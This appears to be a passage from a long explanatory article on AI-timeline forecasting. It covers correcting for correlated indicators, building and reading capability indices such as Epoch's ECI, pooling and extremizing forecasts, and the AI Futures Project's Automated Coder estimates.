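Most of the damage happens at low correlations. A correlation of only 0.2, which many people would ignore, takes 26 points off the forecast.

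The last column is n / [1 + (n − 1)r], which approaches 1/r as n grows. At a correlation of 0.8, any number of indicators counts as at most 1.25 independent ones, so even a thousand could raise the 20% only to 37%. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five independent indicators.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources estimating an unknown quantity is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds tend to be "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains their calculation for equally correlated experts, which finds the error that remains after consulting all of them and then the number of independent experts that would leave the same error. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, adds that this equivalent number can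 be determined exactly in some cases and only bounded in others.

If every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first principal component accounts for [1 + (n − 1)r]/n of the variation. Zhu reports an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks, which gives 81%, close to the observed 79%. A forecaster who used that correlation in the correction formula would treat the 12 benchmarks as little more than one indicator. This would discount them too heavily if much of the 0.79 comes from release dates.

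The correction can go wrong when the indicators are not equally strong. If one indicator has a ratio of 10, another has a ratio of 1, and r is 0.8, the formula reduces the combined ratio from 10 to 3.6. If the second indicator is normally as informative as the first, its neutral reading is a reason for doubt. If it has nothing to do with the milestone, the forecaster should have left it out and kept the ratio of 10.

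### Causes, effects and the base rate

Indicators of different kinds can also overlap. More computing power makes models better, customers pay for better models, and the revenue helps pay for more computing power. A forecaster who updates separately on computing power, model quality and revenue may count the same development more than once.

Ruan and colleagues found that the first link is very tight within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Their measure of general capability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and this relationship accounted for more than 90% of the variation. So if a company announces that it has trained a larger version of an existing model, most of the later improvement in test scores can be predicted from the announcement. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so the scores of an entirely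 new family provide more new information.

A forecaster can avoid double counting a cause and its effect by judging the effect as if she already knew the cause. In an invented example, record test scores and strong revenue from coding tools each have a likelihood ratio of 2 when judged alone. Multiplying the odds by both ratios would raise a 20% forecast to 50%. But given the record scores, she expects strong revenue in 90% of the worlds where the milestone is reached and in 80% of those where it is not. The second ratio is therefore 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and the forecast rises only to 36%.

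Spending is harder to classify because part of it rests on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies with the largest investments often make the boldest predictions about AI, so the spending and the predictions reinforce each other. They add that a company may invest because it fears falling behind a competitor, without having independently concluded that transformative AI is close. If one company raises its budget and four others follow for this reason, the four later increases provide very little evidence about the technology.

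Overlap between the indicators and the base rate is easy to miss when the base rate comes from other people's forecasts. Suppose the forecaster starts with the LEAP panel's answers from April and May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared that February, so the panellists could already take it into account, and she should not update on it again. She can count GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, which came in September, but only as far as they exceeded what the panel would have predicted, because the panellists had already allowed for continued improvement in AI. It helps to write the date of the latest evidence beside the base rate.

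### Claude Opus 4.6 in the AI Futures forecast

Double counting is harder to recognise when one piece of evidence changes several parts of a model. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced, depends heavily on METR's time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 entered the new forecast in three ways:

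- It was one of the new models in the data, along with Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2.
- These models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo reduced the 80% time horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

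A simple extrapolation shows the rough size of each effect. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. If a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching a three-year horizon takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old doubling time. The new doubling time shortens this by 19 months, to 49, and the lower requirement shortens it by another 6 months, to 43. The group's own model reaches the milestone sooner because it also accounts for AI speeding up AI research.

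Using one model in all three places is not necessarily a mistake. In a joint model, the forecaster assigns a probability to every combination of current horizon, doubling time and requirement. She then estimates how probable the new result is under each combination and applies Bayes' rule once. This can change several of the settings together, because more than one of them helps to explain the result.

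Adjusting the settings one at a time can inflate the forecast. A surprisingly high horizon might come from faster growth, from a single jump that will not repeat, or from measurement error. Measurement error is a serious possibility for Opus 4.6, because the confidence interval around its 50% horizon is very wide. A joint model has to divide 100% of its probability among such explanations. Someone who adjusts each setting separately can attribute the whole surprise to faster growth, then count the same result again when setting the requirement.

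The case for the lower requirement depends on what impressed Kokotajlo. The requirement is the horizon at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, so it links METR's measure to real work. If Opus 4.6 was more useful in real projects than a 70-minute horizon would suggest, that is new evidence for a lower requirement. If the horizon itself impressed him, he had already counted it. For any given level of usefulness, a longer horizon is a reason to *raise* the requirement, because the same amount of real work then corresponds to a longer horizon.

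The AI Futures Project gives only the model's "impressiveness" as the reason, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from new evidence. Some of it probably did, since people used Opus 4.6 for a lot of work that looks nothing like METR's tasks. A forecaster can check for double counting by asking whether she would still have lowered the requirement if the model had been just as useful but had a shorter measured horizon. If not, she is counting the horizon twice.

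The update lists further evidence of the same progress. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also continued to expect automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gives these opinions a little weight because, it argues, an Automated Coder by 2029 would be more doubtful if nobody at the companies expected one. This is sound, but the researchers had also seen the public results, so their opinions add evidence only where they rest on unreleased models or other private information.

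### Agreement among forecasts

Published forecasts can share evidence, so treating them as independent counts that evidence more than once. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also explains a change of forecast, and its main reasons include the fast growth of METR's time horizons in 2025 and Opus 4.6, which exceeded the author's expectations. Someone who updates on those horizons, then on the forecasts from the AI Futures Project and Redwood Research, uses much of the same evidence three times.

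Errors in shared data also affect every forecast that uses the data. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had to estimate the rest. If those estimates are too high, they exaggerate the horizons of the best models and make all the forecasts based on those horizons too early, without causing the forecasters to disagree.

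This is the main problem with RAND's claim that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are independent methods whose agreement strengthens the signal. Sarma and colleagues describe the methods in ways that bear out their own warning about correlated errors:

- Prediction markets often move quickly toward earlier dates after a major model release, so they respond to the same news as everyone else.
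- The review calls computing power, benchmark results and time horizons "independent trend lines", although computing power is one of the main causes of the other two.
- As a sign of agreement across methods, the review cites an "independent" European assessment. That assessment reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published it.

The methods differ in some of their weaknesses. The wording of a survey question cannot distort a model based on computing power, and a trader who manipulates a thin market does not change the survey results. If the methods' forecasts shift together, the shift is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one method. Agreement doesn't rule out an error they all share, such as the belief that AI systems with better test scores will soon be able to do most jobs.

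If each of the three methods has a ratio of 2, again an invented figure, and they are independent, together they raise a forecast from 20% to 67%. With a correlation of 0.5, they raise it to 41%, compared with 33% for a single method. RAND is right that agreement strengthens the signal, but the effect may be small. But the forecasts are not just copies of each other. The AI Futures medians moved earlier in the first months of 2026, while Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved later between October 2025 and June 2026.

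News coverage is an extreme case, because one event can produce hundreds of reports. The Indian Express, Infobae and Lorica all wrote about METR's study of research at Anthropic, but it is still one study of one company. Further reports matter only if the forecaster doubts the first. If a newspaper cites an anonymous source who claims that a laboratory has automated its programming, a second newspaper's report makes the claim more credible only if it has its own source.

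### Removing the overlap

The forecaster can find most overlaps by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For AI, even a rough one is helpful:

> computing power → model ability → test scores → forecasts
>
> model ability → revenue → spending on more computing power

She then groups indicators that mainly reflect the same part of the diagram and makes one update per group. The AuditForecast system described earlier similarly merges factors with a common cause. Groups can also affect one another, so she should judge each group's ratio as if she already knew the evidence in the groups before it.

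The next table applies this to seven invented indicators, each of which would have a ratio of 1.5 if it were the only evidence.

| Group | Indicators | All ratios multiplied | One update, given the groups above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Longer time horizon, coding record, science record | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Money | Revenue from coding tools, data-centre spending | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Opinion | AI Futures median, Metaculus date | 2.3 | 1.1 |
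| Total | | 17 | 2.1 |

The 1.6 for ability comes from the correction formula with a correlation of 0.8. The other two ratios are direct judgements about how much money and opinion add once she knows what the models can do. With a starting probability of 20%, applying all seven ratios gives 81%, and applying the three grouped ratios gives 35%. The 1.2 and the 1.1 are stated explicitly, so readers who disagree with either can challenge it directly.

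Another check is to hide one indicator's reading, predict it from all the others, and then look at the real value. If the prediction was confident and correct, the reading should barely change the forecast. For example, someone who knows a model's scores on five science exams can usually predict the sixth. If the reading is a surprise, the forecaster should ask whether it is more likely if the milestone will be reached than if it won't, because a surprising reading can still be irrelevant.

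She can leave out a whole group in the same way to see how much the forecast depends on it, but she then has to reconsider the ratios of the remaining groups. Without the test scores, for instance, revenue would be one of her few signs of what the models can do, so its ratio should be higher than 1.2.

### The opposite error

A forecaster who has just discovered double counting may throw away good evidence. If the five indicators from the first example have a correlation of 0.2, keeping only one gives a forecast of 33%, when the correct answer is 63%. That error is slightly larger than the error from treating all five as independent.

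Zhu shows how a high correlation between benchmarks can hide useful differences. Four of his 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with software tools. These four did not form a factor of their own in the standard statistical test, but they may still give a forecaster information that a general score does not. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted it from the other 11 benchmarks. Three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one did, lowering the mean squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. This is some evidence that a single number leaves out part of what the tests measure, though the gain is small and reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

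Epoch AI found a possible example of what gets lost. The next component after general capability was high for models that were good at using computers and at long tasks but weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all Anthropic's Claude models. The component was only borderline statistically significant, but it matches Anthropic's focus on coding.

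The article offers two explanations for why scores rise together. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or many separate abilities may all improve because customers want them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but if the abilities are separate, a model could keep setting records while remaining poor at something no developer has worked on, and the milestone might require that ability. For the software milestone, a result on secret 40-hour tasks would then justify a separate update, even if the forecaster has already counted every other test.

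## Building an index and reading a probability from it

Scores on most AI benchmarks rise together, so a forecaster can summarise dozens of them in one number, called an index. Averaging cancels some of the random error in the individual scores. An index can also remain useful after old tests such as MMLU stop distinguishing between models, because new tests can replace them.

To turn an index level into a probability, the forecaster has to know what level the milestone requires, and nobody has measured that. A rise from 150 to 170 shows that models have improved, but it is compatible with either a 5% or a 95% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028.

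### The choices behind any index

Statisticians have long built composite indices for things that have no unit of their own, such as a country's competitiveness. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a standard guide. When the OECD builds an index using the handbook's steps, it starts from an agreed concept and chooses variables that are relevant to it. Expert groups advise on the variables and the weights, and the OECD then tests the result statistically.

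The written milestone gives a forecaster her concept, but she still has several choices to make, and each can change the result. (All the numbers in this part are invented.) She should choose components that bear on the milestone, even if other data are easier to get. For example, a chemistry exam doesn't belong in an index for the software milestone just because every company publishes its score.

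Next, the components need a common scale. Suppose annual revenue from coding tools grows from $1 billion to $10 billion. On a scale where 0 means no revenue and 100 means $100 billion, its score rises from 1 to 10. On a logarithmic scale where 0 means $1 billion and 100 means $100 billion, its score rises from 0 to 50. The logarithmic scale suits things that grow by a steady percentage, but it also makes this growth add more than five times as much to the index.

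Even with equal weights, how much each indicator counts depends on how the forecaster divides up the components. If she splits one coding test into two halves and gives each half the weight of a full component, that test counts twice.

The type of average matters most when abilities are uneven. Suppose one system scores 90 for coding and 10 for long-term memory, and another scores 50 for both. Both have an ordinary average of 50. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is 30 for the first system and 50 for the second. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so it is a poor choice if the milestone requires both abilities.

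Missing scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose an old model scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, for an average of 50%. A new model has taken only the hard test and scores 40%. If the forecaster averages whatever scores are available, the new model looks worse, although it scored twice as high on the only test both models took.

A forecaster can test how much her choice of scales, weights and averages affects the index by recalculating it with other reasonable choices. If the trend changes direction in any of these versions, she should rely on the index very little.

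### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles missing scores by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give every model an ability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises with ability. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

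The method puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the model's ability must be 1 and the hard test's difficulty must be 2. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 88%, which puts its ability at 4. The formula predicts that it would score 98% on the easy test.

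Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with three scores or fewer and chose the values that minimized the squared errors plus a small penalty for extreme values.

The scores are only relative. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, an older test of what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on this scale. The published ECI uses a more convenient scale, on which Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. This scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves".

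Giving each model a single ability score is a strong simplification, but it predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. But the errors have a pattern. Claude models do better at coding and worse with images than their overall ability predicts, while some of Google's Gemini models do worse at coding and better with images.

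This is a drawback for a milestone in a single field, because a specialised model can be very capable in that field and still get a low ECI. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The software engineering index suits the software milestone better, but a model's score on it can be based on as few as two benchmarks.

The ECI also inherits the flaws of its benchmarks. Developers can train their models for popular tests, and Ho and colleagues think their selection of benchmarks probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. They also concede that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight, as in the coding example above. The index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because almost every model has scored close to zero on them, where the curve is flat.

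At the other end of the curve, the formula approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability. The statistician has to replace it with a slightly lower score. With a slope of 1, recording it as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and recording it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the latest version of the index. The problem will grow as models get perfect scores on more tests.

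### The latest value and the trend

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and set an ECI record of 174 with it. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Epoch AI estimates the yearly rise by fitting a straight line to the scores of models that set a record when they came out. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. When Fable 5.2 came out, the line stood at 168 and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new record ran from about 164 to 174, which put Fable 5.2 at the very top of the interval. Even if the trend had not changed, about one new record in twenty would land above the interval, and Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point". Epoch AI had also revised its method after fitting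 the line, though this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well this kind of index detects an acceleration. With a realistic amount of noise, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the simulated pace stayed the same, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if the method detected every real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38 = 2.6.

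The measured pace also depends on which models are included. In METR's study of Anthropic, mentioned earlier, which used the ECI, the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once METR included Anthropic's most recent internal models, Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that the public models alone could support the view that there was one jump and no other change. For a milestone that counts only systems on sale, the public models are the right ones to track, but faster progress inside the company would probably reach customers later.

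Epoch AI's revised method, introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), is meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. It gives GPT-6 Astra, for example, a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. That probability compares two existing models, so the forecaster cannot use it as the probability of the milestone.

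### From a level to a probability

She needs two more things, a projection of the index at the deadline and a guess at the level the milestone requires. Suppose she expects the index to reach x, and describes the required level by a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The milestone comes in time if the required level turns out to be below x:

probability = Φ((x − m)/s)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

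If the index rises 14 points a year from 174 in November 2026, it will reach 204 at the end of 2028. If she thinks Fable 5.2's result was partly luck and starts from Epoch AI's trend line instead, she gets 198. The required levels in the table are invented, and each has a standard deviation of 10.

| Mean guess at the required level | If the index reaches 204 | If the index reaches 198 |
|---|---|---|
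| 185 | 97% | 90% |
| 200 | 66% | 42% |
| 215 | 14% | 4% |

The choice of starting point changes the forecast by 7 to 24 percentage points, while moving the required level from 185 to 215 changes it by more than 80. Refining the projection is therefore of limited use until the forecaster has some evidence about the required level.

The growth rate could also be wrong. Ho and colleagues show that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year because it could not account for the rapid spread of reasoning models. If the pace rose to 20 points a year, the index would reach 217, and the 14% in the bottom row would become more than 50%. She can allow for errors in the projection by giving it its own standard deviation. If this is 8 and the projection's errors are independent of those in the requirement, the combined standard deviation is √(10² +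 8²) = 12.8. The 97% in the table then falls to 93%, and the 14% rises to 20%.

METR's time horizons offer one way to estimate the required level. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb from the ECI's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155, and its 80% horizon is 5.1 doublings short of the software milestone's 40 hours. At 5 points per doubling, the required ECI is about 181.

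But the rule of thumb may no longer hold. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the index rose by only 5 points while the 50% horizon grew from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 12 hours. That is 2.4 doublings, or about 2 points per doubling. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, the required level is 166, which GPT-6 Astra has already passed. Neither 181 nor 166 is reliable, because the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon is large enough to explain much of the difference between them.

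Naam would put the requirement much higher, because he thinks real research tasks are too messy for extrapolations from ECI scores to hold. His objection applies less to the software milestone, which uses a test, than to a milestone about real jobs, but the test's secret tasks might still be messier than METR's. A forecaster who finds him convincing might well set the requirement at 215. His argument and the horizon calculation both concern the required level, so they can change the forecast far more than next month's ECI score can.

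Once a forecaster has used time horizons to set the required level, a new time horizon measurement should change that level and not count as separate evidence for the milestone. A record on a benchmark that the ECI already includes should not count as separate evidence either.

### Two indices of the future

CSET took a different approach in 2020, on a crowd forecasting platform called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) began with three scenarios for technology and security over the next five years, summarised in Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). In one, the United States and China keep a tense balance in economics and security. In another, tensions ease while the global AI industry grows. In the last, globalisation breaks down and AI becomes increasingly national. Crowds are good at forecasting specific events in the near future but struggle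 with questions this broad, so CSET broke the scenarios down into smaller questions.

Many of the smaller questions were about trends with a historical record. For the first 16 such questions to resolve, CSET checked whether the crowd had foreseen departures from the trend, meaning differences between the actual result and a projection from past data. Suppose the projection is 100,000 student visas next year and the crowd expects 80,000. The expected departure is −20,000. An index of such departures leaves out whatever everyone already expected, much as AuditForecast's scope check does.

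CSET said only that crowd forecasting "might be" an effective way to spot departures, and 16 questions are too few to support a stronger claim. Even if a forecast that visas will fall is accurate, someone still has to judge what the fall implies about each scenario. Visas might fall in a world of tense balance as well as in one where globalisation breaks down, so getting a scenario's probability requires estimating how probable the fall is in each, which again means using a likelihood ratio.

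The Singularity Index, published in 2026 by the company Q16, tries to measure directly how much of the distance to superintelligence AI has covered. Q16 estimates the score by combining signals of what the best models can do with structured expert judgement. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for superintelligence. A score of 0.6 would not mean a 60% chance of superintelligence by any given date, though the scale makes the two easy to confuse. The last tenth of the distance could take longer than the rest put together, so even a high score would not show that superintelligence was coming soon.

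Q16 acknowledges that it has not defined the threshold precisely. It also warns that experts tend to be overconfident and to share assumptions, and that a poor choice of experts could bias the result. The current pool of experts is small, and Q16 calls the early readings preliminary. It justifies the index by arguing that AI companies profit from short timelines, while Q16 develops no frontier model. But it offers a paid version of its analysis, a financial interest it discloses. Q16 argues that this interest gives it a reason to be accurate rather than to favour any particular date. That may be true in the long run, but customers are probably more willing to pay for such an index when superintelligence seems close.

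### Recessions, where the outcomes are known

Economists can use past recessions to estimate the probability of a recession at a given index reading. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American organisation, decides when recessions begin and end, and has dated about a dozen since the Second World War. The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes a monthly leading index of indicators that tend to turn before the economy does, such as building permits and share prices.

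To turn such an index into a probability, an economist lists many past months. For each one she records how much the index had changed over the previous six months, and whether a recession began within the next year. She then looks for the numbers a and b that make this formula fit the record best:

log odds of a recession = a + b × percentage change in the index

Suppose she finds that a is −2 and b is −1 (both invented). After a rise of 1%, the log odds are −3 and the probability is 5%. After a fall of 2%, the log odds are 0 and the probability is 50%. After a fall of 4%, the probability is 88%.

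This is almost the same calculation as for the ECI. The 2% fall, where the probability is 50%, corresponds to the mean guess at the required level. Like the standard deviation, b sets how sharp the threshold is, with a larger b making it sharper. The economist estimates both the threshold and b from past periods with and without recessions, whereas the mean and standard deviation in the ECI table were invented.

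Even with real cases to learn from, these models can fail badly. In October 2022, a Bloomberg Economics model gave a 100% probability of an American recession within a year. The Conference Board's index also pointed to a recession and kept doing so through 2023, but none came. The models had only a dozen recessions to learn from, and the recovery from the pandemic was unlike most of the earlier cases. A forecast of 100% for an event that doesn't happen gets the worst possible Brier score. It also corresponds to infinite odds, so no later evidence could have lowered it.

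AI forecasters also have fewer past cases to compare with the present. A leading index rises and falls, so this month's value usually resembles earlier values whose outcomes are known. The ECI record only goes up, and every forecast for 2028 depends on levels that no model has yet reached.

A forecaster can partly make up for this by practising on smaller milestones. Before anyone knows the result, she writes down the index level at which she expects a model to pass some new coding test, then later compares her guess with the actual level. If her guesses typically miss by 15 points, a standard deviation of 10 is too small. With 15, the 97% in the table falls to 90%, and the 14% rises to 23%. Even 15 may be too small, because the software milestone is further away than any practice case.

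## Mixing several models and choosing the weights

A forecaster will usually get different probabilities from an index and a time-horizon trend. Suppose she gets a 10% chance of the software milestone from the index and 60% from the trend (both figures are invented). She can't prove either wrong, but she has to publish one number.

### Two kinds of average

Linear pooling is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, 10% and 60% give 35%.

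Logarithmic pooling is a weighted average of the log odds. A probability of 10% has log odds of −2.20, and 60% has log odds of 0.41. Their average is −0.90, which corresponds to odds of 0.41 and a probability of 29%. For weights w1, w2 and so on that add up to 1:

linear: probability = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + …

logarithmic: log odds = w1 × (log odds of p1) + w2 × (log odds of p2) + …

Linear pooling is appropriate when you believe that one of the models is right but don't know which. Each model's weight is the probability that it is the right one. Suppose the index and the trend each have a weight of 50%. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, the index is right in 500, and the milestone comes in time in 50 of those. The trend is right in the other 500, and the milestone comes in time in 300 of those. The milestone therefore comes in time in 350 of the 1,000 worlds, which gives a combined probability of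 35%.

Logarithmic pooling suits people who have read the same evidence but disagree about its strength. If two people start from the same base rate, and one applies a likelihood ratio of 2 and the other 8, the pooled probability is the same as if both had used 4, the geometric mean.

The choice matters most when one model gives a probability near 0% or 100%. If the index gave 0.1% instead of 10%, the linear pool would be 30% and the logarithmic pool 4%. If it gave 0%, the logarithmic pool would be 0% whatever the trend showed. Someone who pools log odds should therefore check that good evidence supports any extreme probability a model gives.

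With fixed weights, the linear pool also gives different results depending on whether the forecaster updates on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose some news has a 60% chance of appearing if the milestone is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 2. Updating the linear pool's 35% gives 52%, but updating each model first and then averaging gives 47%. The logarithmic pool rises to 45% in either order. The linear results differ because the news is also evidence about which model is right. Its probability was 48% under the trend model and only 33% under the index model, so Bayes' rule raises the trend's weight from 50% to 59%. With the new weights, the average of the updated forecasts is also 52%. Few people who publish weighted forecasts revise their weights this way.

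For forecasts of a date, she should pool the probabilities for each year and then find the median. In another invented case, one model spreads its probability evenly from 2027 to 2031 and another from 2035 to 2055. Their medians, 2029 and 2045, average 2037, but an equal mixture of the two models reaches 50% in 2031.

### Extremizing

Both kinds of average lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be a mistake when the forecasters know different things. If two people start at 50% and each learns a separate fact with a likelihood ratio of 2, each will forecast 67%, and any average of their forecasts will also be 67%. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds by 4 and forecast 80%.

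Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%. Jonathan Baron and colleagues made the case for it in 2014. The usual formula multiplies the average log odds by a factor d greater than 1:

log odds of the final forecast = d × (average log odds)

In the example, d should be 2. If both people had learned the same fact, 67% would be correct and d should be 1. If their facts partly overlapped, d should be between 1 and 2, and the earlier correction for correlated indicators can suggest a value.

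Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested extremizing on a forecasting system that runs a language model ten times on each question. Each run searches the news differently, so the runs have partly different information. The plain average of the ten had a Brier score of 0.1140, and extremizing with a factor of √3, about 1.73, improved it to 0.1085. Part of this gain came from correcting the language models' tendency to hedge toward 50% even when they had good evidence, rather than from their different information. Extremizing also improved human superforecasters' predictions on the benchmark, with the best results at a factor of 1.72.

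AI forecasters mostly read the same test scores, revenue figures and reports, so a factor of 1.73 would overstate their combined knowledge. It would suit a group in which one person had worked in a lab, another had studied payroll records, and neither had seen the other's data.

When a milestone has a low base rate, extremizing away from 50% can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters start at 10%, and each learns a separate fact with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each says 25%, but someone with both facts would say 50%. Extremizing the pooled 25% away from 50% with a factor of 1.73 gives 13%. The forecaster should instead apply the factor to the distance the pooled log odds have moved from the base rate.

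### Three dates for the Automated Coder

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used linear pooling in the AI Futures Project's forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive. Three methods each estimate how much *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) an Automated Coder requires. A model of AI progress then calculates when the leading company will have that much.

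- *Time horizon.* The authors extrapolate METR's measurements until they reach the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs.
- *Coding uplift.* They estimate how much AI speeds up programmers today and how quickly this is growing.
- *Revenue.* They relate the leading developer's annual revenue to its ECI score, and guess how much it will earn when the milestone arrives.

The simple version of the uplift method, which appeared earlier, extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI is no help at all:

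months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

With Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs (2 now, 20 for the Automated Coder and a doubling every five months), this takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The full model's median uplift for the Automated Coder is 32, which alone would add three to four months to the simple answer. But its uplift grows faster as AI takes over more of the coding, and its computing power becomes more productive as AI speeds up research. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post quotes October 2027 as the median of Kokotajlo's uplift method, seven months before the simple answer.

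The estimates behind the five-month doubling time start with two surveys of Anthropic staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another about seven months later. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the second model, Mythos Preview, was better than Anthropic's long-term trend would have predicted. It argues that any exaggeration by staff matters only if it is growing. However, the first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so a change in who answered could look like growth in uplift.

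Kokotajlo then lengthened the doubling time to five months, partly in deference to his co-author Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both sensed slower growth. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the simple model would give November 2027 instead of May 2028.

The revenue method requires even more judgement. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points so far, and the model has the ECI rising by 15 points a year. The authors expect revenue growth to slow, so they use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. If the Automated Coder arrives when revenue is ten times today's level, sixfold growth gets there in 15 months. If it takes a hundred times today's level, the answer is 31 months. (Both multiples are invented.)

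### The weights and the result

Each of the three authors chose his own weights, and uplift received the most weight. According to the reader's comment, uplift has a weight of 49.9% in Kokotajlo's forecast, which leaves about half for time horizon and revenue together. The AI Futures Project prefers uplift because the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is clearer for uplift than for revenue or time horizon, and because uplift minus one has grown more steadily relative to effective compute than time horizon has. Time horizon keeps some weight because it is easier to measure than uplift and closer to coding ability than revenue is.

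Readers of the post challenged these choices. One argued that uplift measures how much AI helps programmers, not whether a company could do without them, since any multiple of zero programmers is still zero. Someone replied that AI will take over the work gradually, so uplift shows how close AI is to doing all of it. That holds only if AI learns to do the last tasks, such as deciding what to build, at about the same rate as the earlier ones.

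Other readers distrusted revenue as an indicator because it can rise when more companies run trials or when suppliers finance their own customers. Price competition can also hold it down while the models improve. The group's own *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had rejected revenue extrapolation in 2025, partly because it was unclear how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

After mixing the methods, the authors adjusted the results by hand. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events had roughly kept pace with *AI 2027*, the group's detailed scenario of fast AI progress. He also became slightly more confident because the methods agreed. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead thought his version was too confident, so he cut its probability from 70% to 60% for January 2030 and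 from nearly 90% to 80% for January 2035.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All these dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. The medians differ by 26 months, but the 90% dates differ by 40 years. The forecasters mostly agree that the milestone could come soon, but disagree about how much probability to leave for a long delay. News reports that mention only the medians leave out most of this disagreement.

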